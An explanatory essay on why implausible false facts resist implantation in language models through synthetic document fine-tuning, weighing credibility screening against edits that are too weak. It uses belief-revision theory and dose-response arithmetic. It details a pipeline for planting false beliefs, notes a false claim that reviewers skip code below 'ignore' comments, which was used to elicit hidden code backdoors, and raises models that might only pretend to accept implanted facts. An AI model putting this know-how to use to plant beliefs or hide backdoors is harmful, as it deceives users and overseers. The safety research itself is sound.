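# Why implausible facts resist implantation in language models: credibility screening or edits that are too weak

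## Implanting facts and the two explanations of resistance

Knowledge editing changes what an already trained language model treats as true. AI safety researchers sometimes use it to implant false facts, for instance to replace a model's knowledge of how to make a poison with harmless nonsense, and they have found that some false facts take hold much better than others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tens of thousands of machine-written documents. One set of documents presented it as common knowledge that cakes bake at 450°F, a hundred degrees hotter than the standard advice. Another did the same for the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square.

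Training implanted the cake fact well. The trained model used 450°F in rough estimates about the bakery business, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, kept to that figure through nearly 1,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of reasoning, even though it noted that 350°F is common advice. Training implanted the gravity fact only partly. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when the researchers showed it a passage stating that law and asked what was false. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same split six months earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which applied the cube law in problems but identified the true law when shown both versions.

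Two things could explain why the gravity claim resisted implantation. One is credibility screening, in which the model discounts training text when the content or the source is not credible. The other is insufficient edit strength, meaning that the training was too weak to overcome what the model had already learned about gravity, and more training would have worked.

### How a fact gets into a model

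A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Pretraining sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting them after each batch to make the text in that batch slightly more probable. The model completes "gravity follows an inverse" with "square" because the phrase nearly always continues that way in its training text, not because anyone entered the fact directly. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller and more selective body of text.

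Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often train a low-rank adapter instead. They freeze each weight matrix W and learn a correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Both research groups mostly used rank 64. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, the adapter then has about one million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million in W. This limit could matter for facts that resist implantation, because Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights implanted their least plausible facts better than adapters did.

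Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact. Prompting puts the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, and leaves the weights unchanged. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best. Direct weight editing computes a targeted change to a few weight matrices. They used AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a lookup table and alters it so that the internal representation of a subject (the best temperature for baking a cake) retrieves a new answer (450°F). AlphaEdit also restricts the change to protect other knowledge. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model further on many documents that presuppose the fact, much as pretraining would have done if the fact were true.

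Prompted models tended to go along with the false fact until someone challenged them. AlphaEdit consistently performed poorly, often implanting one aspect of a story but not the rest. Only synthetic document fine-tuning regularly implanted facts that survived scrutiny, so most of the argument about plausibility concerns that method.

### The document pipeline

Wang and colleagues adapted the pipeline from earlier work, and Slocum and colleagues refined it. Researchers still use it, as in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which uses 10,000 documents per fact for its standard comparison models. Slocum and colleagues' version works as follows.

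1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. An inverse cube law raises the question of whether a year on Earth keeps its length, and the description can supply an answer.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific ideas within each type and writes the documents.
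3. A language model critiques and revises each document, chiefly to remove contradictions and placeholder text.
4. The researchers put a short fixed tag at the head of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these two measures the trained model drags the implanted fact into conversations about other things.
5. They fine-tune the model on the mixture, typically 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. At roughly 500 tokens per document, that is 20 million tokens devoted to a single fact.

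Consistency matters more than realism. Slocum and colleagues got large gains from making documents agree with the universe context and state the fact plainly, but little from making them look authentic. A bug in Wang and colleagues' first version also suggests that consistency matters. The model writing their first drafts never saw the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it, and the revision step seemed to help enormously. After they fixed the bug, revision helped less.

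### Four categories of fact

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 facts for their main experiments and sorted them into four categories by prior plausibility, meaning how likely the model finds a fact before any edit. The last column of the table shows the results of synthetic document fine-tuning.

| Category | What the fact conflicts with | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training data, which ends before the event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | High belief, but the unedited model often leans towards the false version already |
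| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of a particular recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | High belief that generally survives challenge |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on inspection | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | High belief that mostly survives challenge |
| Egregious | Basic scientific or historical knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Uneven belief, weaker in practical tasks and often lost under critique |

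Wang and colleagues had found a similar decline across three categories. On their hardest test, in which the model sees the true and false accounts side by side and chooses the more likely one, belief fell steadily as the facts became less plausible.

The high scores in the top row are partly due to the choice of events. Slocum and colleagues picked newsworthy events that tended to be surprising, so the false version, in which the surprising thing never happened, often seemed more likely to a model that had been trained on neither version.

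The bottom row contains both cakes and gravity. Slocum and colleagues classed both facts as egregious, along with claims that the Berlin Wall was a Western intelligence fabrication and that honeybees can break the sound barrier, so the category cannot explain the contrast between cakes and gravity. The categories are rough judgements by people, and the model's own probabilities offer a finer measure. Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. They used the probability it assigned to the false option to predict how well each fact would be implanted. The fit was good for such a crude measure, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less predictive.

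### What counts as belief

These experiments do not settle whether a language model can believe anything. In them, "belief" means consistent behaviour. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a fact if it behaves in line with that fact across a wide range of contexts. Researchers usually measure this by the belief rate, the share of test responses that agree with the implanted fact rather than the true one. Another language model judges the open-ended answers, and the researchers generally discard ambiguous ones.

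The easiest tests are direct questions, either open-ended or multiple-choice. Indirect tasks depend on the fact without stating it. For the cake fact, Slocum and colleagues asked for smart-oven code, safety protocols for commercial kitchens, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also pressured the model by telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asking it to find the errors in text that agreed with the implanted fact, and having a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Finally, they used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

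This variety is necessary because a high score on a few questions proves little. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' question types when simply told to pretend that honey spoils quickly. Adding a warning that the model had been fine-tuned on something false barely changed the result. When Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction, the pretence broke down once they also told the model to scrutinise its own reasoning, so the outcome may depend on the wording or the fact. They found a clearer difference between pretending and training in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. In these scenarios, the model told to pretend dropped subtle and pre-cutoff facts far more readily than the model trained on documents.

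### Credibility screening and insufficient edit strength

The best argument for credibility screening comes from pretraining. Web text is full of satire, fiction, spam and honest error, and a model predicts it better by tracking which claims go with which kind of text. An absurd claim is a strong cue that a text belongs with the fiction and the spam. A model could therefore become very good at predicting documents about cubic gravity without changing its answers in ordinary conversation, because it would have learned that such documents exist but little about gravity. Slocum and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model might recognise that the documents are false, and then ignore them or only pretend to comply. Screening only requires that the same training step change different things in the model when the text looks false, not that the network contain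 a deliberate censor.

The argument that edits are too weak starts from the training algorithm, which has no mechanism for rejecting implausible claims. Every step makes the training text more probable, regardless of its content. Facts differ in how much earlier training an edit has to overcome. The inverse square law appears in countless textbooks and worked problems, and it is linked to orbits, tides and satellites, so pretraining has reinforced it heavily. A cake's baking temperature is a kitchen convention, and much less depends on it. Twenty million tokens might change the model's answers to ordinary physics problems but not its response to a request for critique, as we would expect from an incomplete edit. Slocum and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they introduce their categories, describing some facts as having to override "deeply entrenched beliefs". Wang and colleagues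 report that using more documents and making more passes through them both increased belief. Researchers can also vary the strength of an edit in other ways, such as by changing the rank of the adapter or the size of the weight change.

An edit can also fail for mundane reasons. In a second experiment, the person who ran the honey test tried to teach Llama that bleach is an effective sports drink, but the model did not act on the claim when a user proposed to drink some. The experimenter's main guess was that three passes over 10,000 documents were too little fine-tuning for a fact even more absurd than most in the original work. A commenter instead suspected the documents, since the model that wrote them might have balked at the task and left the claim vague or contradicted it. If so, the failure is not evidence for or against either explanation.

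Both explanations predict the pattern across the four categories, so it cannot distinguish between them. A credibility screen should catch implausible facts, and those facts are also far from what the model learned in pretraining, so an edit may be too weak to implant them.

Credibility screening could be strict or graded, and the two versions predict different things. Under strict screening, the model either accepts a fact or rejects it, and below some level of plausibility no number of documents helps. Under graded discounting, an implausible document still has some effect, so enough of them might eventually implant the fact. This makes graded discounting hard to distinguish from the explanation that the edit is too weak, since both imply that more training could help. But if credibility sets the discount, a disclaimer or a disreputable source should weaken a document's effect even when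 the fact and the number of documents stay the same. If resistance comes only from the fact's distance from what the model learned in pretraining, there is no reason to expect that.

Screening could also happen either during training or while the model is answering. Screening during training would keep the fact from being stored as a fact about the world. Compartmentalisation is similar: the model learns to assert the fact only in a marked context such as role-play, and answers ordinary questions as before. With screening while answering, the model would store the fact but reject it when something in the question prompts a comparison with other knowledge. The gravity model fits screening while answering better, since a strict screen during training should have kept the cube law out of its physics answers as well. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with a claim that human reviewers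 always skip code below an "ignore" comment. The model almost always rejected the claim when they laid out the true and false accounts, but sometimes wrote such comments when they instructed it to hide backdoors in code. They also got that behaviour by just stating the claim in the system prompt, so using a fact in a task need not mean that the fact is deeply implanted.

A researcher whose implant failed has to decide whether to train on more documents. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating 40,000 documents at about $80 per fact with the model they mostly used, so a corpus ten times the size would cost around $800, not counting training. If the edit was too weak, the larger corpus is worth the money. If strict screening happens during training, the money is wasted, and the researcher should instead change what makes the documents look false, if possible. If screening happens while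 the model answers, the larger corpus might raise the score on physics problems but not the critique score, and someone who tested only the problems would think the implant had succeeded.

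## What each explanation predicts as the dose rises

A researcher deciding whether to pay for a larger corpus wants to know how belief grows with the dose, or amount of intervention. The dose could be the number of documents or training steps, the rank of the adapter, or the size of the weight change. A dose-response curve plots the belief rate against the dose, and its plateau is the belief rate it approaches as the dose increases. In their simplest forms, credibility screening and insufficient edit strength imply differently shaped curves. The shapes for screening come from logicians who studied how a rational agent should treat information that conflicts with its beliefs. The shape for an edit that is too weak follows from the arithmetic of training.

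### Rules that reject new information

The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all of its own logical consequences. When the agent learns a new sentence A, it moves to a revised set, K * A. AGM's postulates require, among other things, that K * A be consistent whenever A is and that it not depend on A's wording. Under the success postulate, A always belongs to K * A, so the agent accepts any new information, even that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and gives up any old beliefs that conflict with it.

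Real agents often reject what they hear, so Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, dropped the success postulate. Their rule adds a set C of credible sentences:

- If A is in C, the agent revises as usual and ends up with K * A.
- If A is not in C, the agent keeps K exactly as it was.

One of several ways to decide what belongs in C is to give the agent a set of core beliefs and count a sentence as credible unless those beliefs imply that it is false. This could explain the contrast between cakes and gravity. If the core includes basic physics but not kitchen conventions, a baking temperature of 450°F is credible, however odd, and the cube law is not.

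Under this rule, repeating a rejected sentence has no effect, because each rejection leaves K unchanged and the agent rejects the sentence again. The dose-response curve is therefore flat at zero.

That argument assumes that C stays fixed, but C can change. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021), in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*, study agents whose set of acceptable sentences changes from one revision to the next. In their example, an agent believes Karl is a camel with either one hump or two. It readily accepts that he has two, but then refuses to believe he has none. Fine-tuning gives even less reason to expect a fixed C. If a language model screens its training text, the screening depends on the same weights that training is changing, so early documents could make later ones more or less credible.

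An explanation can also make a claim believable when repetition does not. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, give the example of someone who hears that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. The listener puts the claim on hold, then accepts it on learning that the King visited a local school. Hansson and colleagues' core-belief version cannot reproduce this. It treats any consequence of a credible sentence as credible, so if the lunch and the school visit are credible together, the lunch must already have been credible alone. Booth and Varzinczak's rules drop that requirement. Synthetic documents are more like the lunch and the visit together, since the universe context behind them supplies background and reasons. Under rules like these, better explanations might implant a fact when more copies of the bare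 claim would not.

Some revision rules also include an intermediate level of credibility. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) divides sentences into highly credible, half-credible and incredible ones. The agent accepts a highly credible sentence and ignores an incredible one. When it hears a half-credible sentence A, it keeps only the beliefs that K and K * A have in common, so it stops believing that A is false but does not start believing that A is true. A language model in this state would assert neither the inverse square law nor the cube law. If it chose at random when forced to pick one, its belief rate would be about 50%.

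The effect of hearing a half-credible sentence A a second time also depends on whether credibility stays fixed. If A remains half-credible, the second hearing changes nothing, because the agent has already dropped the belief that A is false. But Garapa and colleagues' construction treats any sentence compatible with the agent's current beliefs as highly credible. If the agent reassesses credibility after the first hearing, A becomes highly credible, and the agent believes it on the second hearing.

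### Rules under which repetition works

*Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) replaces the success postulate with a weaker one, under which the agent comes to believe any consistent sentence after some finite number of repetitions. Each repetition makes the sentence slightly more plausible, even if the agent's beliefs do not yet change. The steps are so small that an agent who believes a sentence is false must become undecided about it before believing it is true.

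Ranking possible worlds by plausibility lets us calculate how many repetitions it takes to make an agent believe a sentence A. The most plausible worlds have rank 0, and less plausible worlds have higher whole numbers. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds at rank 0, and its degree of disbelief in A is the lowest rank of any world where A is true. *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change* (Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny, 2026) defines an operator that adds a fixed amount x to the rank of every world where A is false, then lowers all the ranks equally until the lowest is 0 again. If the initial degree of disbelief is d, n repetitions raise the worlds where A is false by nx relative to those where A is true, so the agent believes A once nx exceeds d. The number of repetitions needed therefore grows in proportion to the initial disbelief, and enough repetitions will make the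 agent believe any consistent sentence.

Hunter (2016), in *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision*, shows how to model a sentence that no number of reports can make an agent believe. In his example, a dog owner hears reports that the dog is overweight and that it can fly. Worlds where the dog is overweight start at rank 10, and each report has strength 2. Hunter says that five reports convince the owner that the dog is overweight, but five only make the ranks equal, which leaves the owner undecided until a sixth report.

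The worlds in which the dog can fly start at rank ω, the first infinite number. After n reports that it can fly, the worlds in which it can't fly have risen to rank 2n. This is below ω however large n is, so no finite number of ordinary reports can convince the owner; only a report of infinite strength could.

The owner can still learn that a flying dog would have hollow bones without changing any belief about real dogs, because this information only reorders the worlds at infinite ranks. This resembles compartmentalisation in a language model, which could learn a great deal about a universe with cubic gravity without believing that it is ours.

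Screening can also be combined with gradual gains in plausibility. In *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, Booth, Fermé and colleagues describe an agent that refuses to believe an incredible sentence but finds it a little more plausible each time it is repeated. Their example is an amateur painter who thinks a new painting is bad and doesn't change his or her mind when several people first praise it. Eventually the painter accepts that it might be good, and then one more compliment is enough to convince them. The agent screens throughout, yet enough repetition always succeeds. Its dose-response curve is flat for a while and then jumps, so someone who stopped during the flat stretch would wrongly conclude that repetition had no effect.

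Infinite ranks cannot literally describe a language model's starting point, because a model gives every possible answer a probability above zero. The log-odds of an answer, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is its probability, are strongly negative when p is tiny but always finite. If no dose can implant a fact, the fact's low prior probability cannot be the whole reason. Something about how training changes the model must stop the probability from rising, as compartmentalisation would.

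### The arithmetic of a weak edit

Schwind, Inoue and colleagues point out in *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* that improvement operators resemble online machine learning, in which each labelled example slightly shifts the estimated probabilities. A toy model of fine-tuning makes the comparison more precise.

Suppose a model can answer a question about gravity with either "cube" or "square". A single adjustable number z, called a logit, determines the probability p of "cube":

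p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this two-answer case, z is the log-odds of "cube". Training on text that says "cube" reduces the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, which is large when the model gives the word a low probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to z is −(1 − p). Gradient descent moves z in the opposite direction, so each step raises z by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate.

The size of that step is the main reason to doubt that training screens claims by credibility. When p is one in a million, 1 − p is almost 1, so the step is about as large as it can be. The steps shrink as the probability of "cube" rises. The loss function therefore pushes hardest on the claims the model rates least probable, whereas credibility screening would discount them.

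To find the total cost of an edit, treat the steps as a continuous process. Since 1 − p equals 1/(1 + e^z), the rate of change is

dz/dt = η / (1 + e^z)

Moving the z terms to one side and integrating from a starting value z₀ to a target z₁ gives the time required:

t = [(z₁ − z₀) + (e^z₁ − e^z₀)] / η

The first bracket is the distance in log-odds. The second reflects the slowdown near the end, when the model already assigns the answer a high probability and each step raises it only slightly. The next table gives the training needed to bring two facts to three levels, in units of 1/η.

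| Prior probability | Cost of reaching 50% | Cost of reaching 90% | Cost of reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6 | 15.8 | 108.2 |
| 1 in a million | 14.8 | 25.0 | 117.4 |

The second fact starts out 10,000 times less likely than the first, but raising it to 90% costs only 1.6 times as much, because the cost depends on the logarithm of the prior probability. Making a fact ten times less likely adds just 2.3 units. If $80 of documents were just enough to raise the first fact to 90%, about $127 would be enough for the second, so an edit that is too weak should be cheap to fix.

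The two rows differ by 9.2 units in every column. The less plausible fact needs those 9.2 units to rise from a probability of one in a million to one in a hundred, and from there its probability rises exactly as the other fact's does. Its dose-response curve is the other fact's curve shifted to the right, and both approach 100%.

During those first 9.2 units, more than a third of the dose needed to reach 90%, the belief rate rises by less than one percentage point. If a researcher plotted only the belief rate, training would appear to have no effect. A plot of the log-odds would show a steady climb, so it is much better for distinguishing slow progress from none.

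Unlike the toy model, a real network has no separate logit for each fact, because the same weights serve many facts and many kinds of text. A step that makes "cube" more likely in a synthetic textbook may raise its probability less in ordinary conversation, and it may disturb the network's knowledge of orbits. The rest of the network's knowledge may also counteract the edit, through at least two routes.

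One possible cause of a plateau is the other text in the training mixture. Suppose a share q of the relevant passages still contains "square". Those passages push z down by ηp, while the others push it up by η(1 − p). The average push is η(1 − q − p), which falls to zero when p reaches 1 − q. If a fifth of the relevant text supports the true law, belief in the false one levels off at 80% no matter how long training continues. The ordinary web pages in the document pipeline could have some effect of this kind, probably larger for gravity than for cakes.

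The other route is any force that pulls the model back towards its original state. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the trained weights towards zero, does this to an adapter, because one with zero weights leaves the original model unchanged. As a rough stand-in, suppose that each step also pulls z back by η times a tenth of the distance it has travelled. The push and the pull then balance at a belief rate of about 53% for the fact that started at one in a hundred, and about 2% for the fact that started at one in a million.

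So an edit that is too weak can produce a low plateau without any screening. Adding documents would not raise this plateau, but easing whatever limits the edit should, for example by reducing the weight decay. Such a limit may be why adapters did worse than full training on Wang and colleagues' least plausible facts. A plateau when one kind of dose is increased is therefore only weak evidence of screening until someone has tried increasing the other kinds.

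### An additive equation, tested on prompts and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026, first posted in November 2025) offer some evidence in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that influences on a real language model add up in log-odds. They studied two ways of changing a model's behaviour without training it. In-context learning puts examples in the prompt. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity while it is answering. They computed each vector as the difference between the model's average activity on two contrasting sets of prompts.

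The behaviour they wanted to change was the model's persona. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would say a certain statement. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. An untouched model rarely answers in line with these personas. The researchers gave it up to 128 examples of answers that did, varied the strength of the steering, and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for a new question. Their equation for the log-odds of a persona-matching answer is

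log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log-odds before any intervention, while a and γ measure how much the steering and the examples, respectively, shift them. The exponent 1 − α allows for diminishing returns. When α is above zero, the hundredth example adds less than the first.

The equation fitted Llama-3.1-8B very well. The researchers fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.98 across the five personas. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model should switch to the persona:

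N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

These predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

Very strong steering broke the pattern, and some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, did not clearly respond to steering at all. The equation also fits average behaviour better than individual answers, and Bigelow and colleagues considered only cases with two alternatives. Most importantly for implanted facts, they never changed the weights and their main experiments concerned personas, so the results do not show that a fact implanted by fine-tuning follows the same equation.

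We can still use the equation to state the dispute if N stands for documents instead of examples. Prior plausibility belongs in b, and credibility, if it matters separately, belongs in γ because it changes how much each document counts. If resistance comes only from an edit that is too weak, facts should differ in b but share the same γ. Under graded discounting, γ is smaller for less credible facts or sources. Under strict screening, γ is zero for some facts, or the documents stop counting after a certain point.

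With diminishing returns, strengthening a weak edit would also take many more documents than in the toy model. If α were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, reaching 50% from a prior of one in a million would require nine times as many documents as reaching it from one in a hundred, compared with 2.7 times in the toy model. Even without screening, a tenfold increase in documents could fail to implant a still less plausible fact.

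### The shapes of the curves

Strict screening could produce a plateau instead of a flat line if the model gives suspicious documents some weight but treats them all as coming from one source. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 99% chance that the source is honest and would write about cubic gravity only if it were real, and a 1% chance that the source is a fabricator who would write the same documents regardless. The reader is then certain to see the documents if the law is real, and has a 1% chance of seeing them if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the documents multiply the odds in favour of the law by 100, whether there are ten of them or 40,000.

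A hundredfold increase in the odds brings the reader to about 50% on a claim with a prior probability of one in a hundred, but only to about one in 10,000 on a claim that starts at one in a million. The plateau is therefore lower for less plausible claims, and more documents from the same source cannot raise it. Synthetic documents may face this limit because all the documents for a fact share a universe context and carry the same tag at the top. Independent sources could raise the plateau, because each could multiply the odds again.

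The simplest versions of the explanations therefore predict the following for an implausible fact, compared with a plausible one.

| Explanation | Log-odds as the dose rises | Dose-response curve |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient edit strength | Start lower, then respond to the dose in the same way | Shifted to the right, with the same plateau |
| Strict screening during training | Never rise, or stop rising early | Flat, or with a lower plateau |
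| Graded discounting | Rise more slowly | Shallower slope, with the same plateau at a large enough dose |

These predictions are for screening during training. If screening happened while the model was answering, the curve for critique questions would level off lower than the curve for physics problems. Wang and colleagues reported that more documents increased belief, which is evidence against a completely flat line in general but fits every other shape in the table. A curve that is still flat at the largest dose tested may rise at higher doses.

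The shallower slope is the hardest of these shapes to recognise. In the toy model, going from 50% to 90% takes 10.2 units whatever the prior, so a weak edit delays the rise without making it more gradual. Suppose instead that a fact starts at one in a hundred but the model discounts each document to 38% of its normal effect. It reaches 50% at 14.8 units, just like the undiscounted fact that started at one in a million, but then needs another 27 units to reach 90%, instead of 10.2. A researcher who measured belief at both points could tell the two cases apart.

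This test stops working when returns diminish. In the additive equation with α at 0.5, going from 50% to 90% takes about 2.6 times as many extra documents for the one-in-a-million fact as for the one-in-a-hundred fact, even with the same γ. The discount produced nearly the same ratio in the toy model. A researcher would need to know how quickly returns diminish to interpret the slope, but the only facts available for estimating that also vary in plausibility.

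In the toy model, the two explanations can predict exactly the same curve of belief against dose. A discount multiplies each step by some fraction, and lowering the learning rate by the same fraction has the same effect. If two facts start from the same prior, and the model discounts one to 38% while the researcher trains the other at 38% of the usual learning rate, their curves will be identical. The researcher couldn't tell these cases apart by measuring belief against dose, and would have to vary the documents' credibility instead.

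## Varying the number of documents for plausible and implausible facts

If an edit is too weak, a stronger one should produce more belief. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the number of documents, the number of passes over them and the size of the model. They concluded that the method could insert all but the most implausible facts at every model size they studied.

They used four false facts at each of three levels of plausibility. One of the events set after the knowledge cutoff was a $5 billion AI project called Gateway, in place of the real $500 billion Stargate. One of the events set before it was a contest between twelve nations to host the 2034 World Cup, for which Saudi Arabia was in reality the only bidder. The egregious group contained the cake and gravity facts, the discovery in 2024 of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the claim that the result of a mathematical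 expression depends on where you are. This group is oddly mixed, since a new dwarf planet would contradict no science and arithmetic that varies by location would contradict most of it.

Each model took four tests:

- **Recall:** a question about the implanted fact with four options, one of which matches it. Untrained models beat the 25% expected from guessing, because the wording sometimes gives the answer away.
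- **Forced choice:** a question with one true and one false option.
- **Open question:** a question that the model answers freely.
- **Side-by-side:** full accounts of the true and false versions, with room to reason about which is more likely.

Only the side-by-side test both shows the model the true version and lets it think before answering.

Models were usually trained on 40,000 documents for one pass, though other runs used between 10,000 and 80,000. Every model tested, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, showed stronger belief after training on more documents. In Llama, extra passes over the same documents raised the scores on all four tests. According to *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, the highest scores came after four passes over 40,000 documents. That is about 80 million tokens of training if the documents averaged 500 tokens each.

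The same forum post gives a rough check on these results. Its author trained Llama on the claim that honey spoils quickly, using three passes over 10,000 documents, and scored 60%, 48%, 78% and 52% on the four tests. Wang and colleagues' charts for egregious facts, read by eye, show about 80%, 60%, 60% and 45% for an equivalent dose of one pass over 30,000 documents. Two of the post's scores were higher and two were lower, so repeating the smaller set worked about as well. But the comparison involves different facts, and it can't show whether repetition works equally well for all of them.

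### From 500 to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues measured the effect of document count over a wider range, training separate models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per fact. The table also gives approximate token counts and the number of training steps at their usual batch size of eight, counting only synthetic documents.

| Documents | Tokens | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
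| 500 | 250,000 | About 60 | Little belief for most facts |
| 2,000 | 1 million | 250 | Belief typically starts to emerge between this dose and the next |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 1,250 | High belief in subtle and pre-cutoff facts on open questions and forced choices |
| 40,000 | 20 million | 5,000 | Further gains on egregious facts and on the side-by-side test |

The last row is the most informative for the dispute because egregious facts were still gaining at the largest dose, 40,000 documents. This counts against any version of strict screening that leaves the curve flat at zero. The sweep also doesn't show a plateau, so the curve for egregious facts might have continued to 100% or levelled off just beyond 40,000 documents.

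The number of documents needed also depended on the test. By 10,000 documents, plausible facts were doing well on open questions and forced choices, but their side-by-side scores continued to improve with more documents. Open questions alone would have suggested that 10,000 documents were enough for a plausible fact. Egregious facts may simply need more documents to go through the same stage, so a low side-by-side score at 40,000 need not mean that the model has a special defence against them.

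This is some evidence that the edits are too weak. But the lag could also come from the model screening facts for credibility as it answers, if more training gradually weakens that screening. The two explanations differ on whether the side-by-side score eventually catches up, and the sweep doesn't go to enough documents to show whether it does for egregious facts.

### Repetition and variety

The sweep changed the number of distinct documents and the number of training steps together. A model trained once on 40,000 documents takes 20 times as many steps as a model trained once on 2,000. To separate the two effects, Slocum and colleagues held the number of steps fixed and reduced the number of distinct documents, so the model trained on each one more often.

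Cutting the number of distinct documents substantially did not reduce belief in the more plausible categories of facts, but it did reduce belief in egregious ones. The only reported figures are for the claim that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment. With 40,000 distinct documents, 80% of answers to open questions agreed with the false claim. With 2,000 documents, each used about 20 times in training, 50% did.

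The result for plausible facts shows that repetition works, although the rational reader of the previous section would learn nothing from seeing the same document again. Even for the "ignore" comment, 20 passes over 2,000 documents got the model halfway. Gradient descent can change a model's answers without new evidence, as long as the model does not yet predict the training text well.

That last condition may explain why variety helped the egregious fact. After several readings, a model can predict a document partly by memorising its wording, and the document then has less effect on anything else the model knows. A plausible fact may have taken hold by then, but an egregious fact requires a larger change to the model, so it may still need more training after the repeated documents have stopped helping. On this account, 40,000 distinct documents simply change the model more than 2,000 documents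 read 20 times.

Credibility screening could also explain this result, since many different documents look like corroboration and an absurd claim needs more corroboration than an ordinary one. The fixed-step runs don't rule this out. A 30-point drop on one fact and one test is also weak evidence for either explanation.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues varied diversity more directly by keeping the total at 40,000 documents and changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the low end, the documents were only paraphrases of the universe context. Greater diversity made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on tests of whether the model used the fact elsewhere, such as in estimates and practical tasks.

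In a compatible result, Wang and colleagues found that a million tokens of paraphrases worked about as well as a million tokens of revised documents on the side-by-side test. Paraphrases can therefore teach a model which account to choose, but variety seems to matter more for connecting that account to the rest of what the model knows. If so, the number of documents alone is a poor measure of dose, because 40,000 paraphrases would be equivalent to 40,000 varied documents on one test but not on another.

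### Smaller adapters and larger models

A small adapter might limit how strongly a model can believe an implanted fact, however many documents it is trained on. Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme case by reducing the adapter's rank from 64 to 1, which leaves one sixty-fourth of the trainable parameters. After one pass over 40,000 documents, belief in the implanted facts was much weaker in the rank-1 model than in the rank-64 model. After ten passes, belief was strong in the rank-1 model too.

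At least in these runs, then, the low rank slowed the edit without tightly limiting how strong it could become. This suggests another explanation for Wang and colleagues' finding that training all the weights worked better than adapters on egregious facts. Full training may have made more progress in the same number of steps, in which case an adapter trained for longer might have matched it.

Ten passes over 40,000 documents come to about 200 million tokens, far more than in the main experiments. Slocum and colleagues trained the weakest adapter for this long but did not report a rank-64 run of the same length. Such a run on the egregious facts would have extended the dose-response curve to ten times as many document readings, without adding distinct documents.

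If screening depends on a model noticing that a document is absurd, larger, more capable models should resist more, because they should be better at noticing. Wang and colleagues trained three Claude models of increasing capability on the egregious facts (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Overall belief stayed roughly constant. They repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT models and on a set of models that differed only in scale. Scores on the forced-choice and side-by-side tests stayed flat or rose in every case.

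Slocum and colleagues found the same with six facts, two of them egregious, in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Belief on open questions was already near its maximum and barely changed with model size, but belief on the forced-choice and side-by-side tests was higher in larger models. They suggest this is because larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data, which would give each document more effect.

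These trends are evidence against a credibility screen that grows stronger with capability. They don't rule out a screen of constant strength, or one that strengthens more slowly than learning from each document improves. The strongest models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so the trends may not continue in much more capable models. Slocum and colleagues developed their pipeline on Llama 3 70B, which showed the most belief of the open models. Some Gemma and Qwen scores were about 20% lower.

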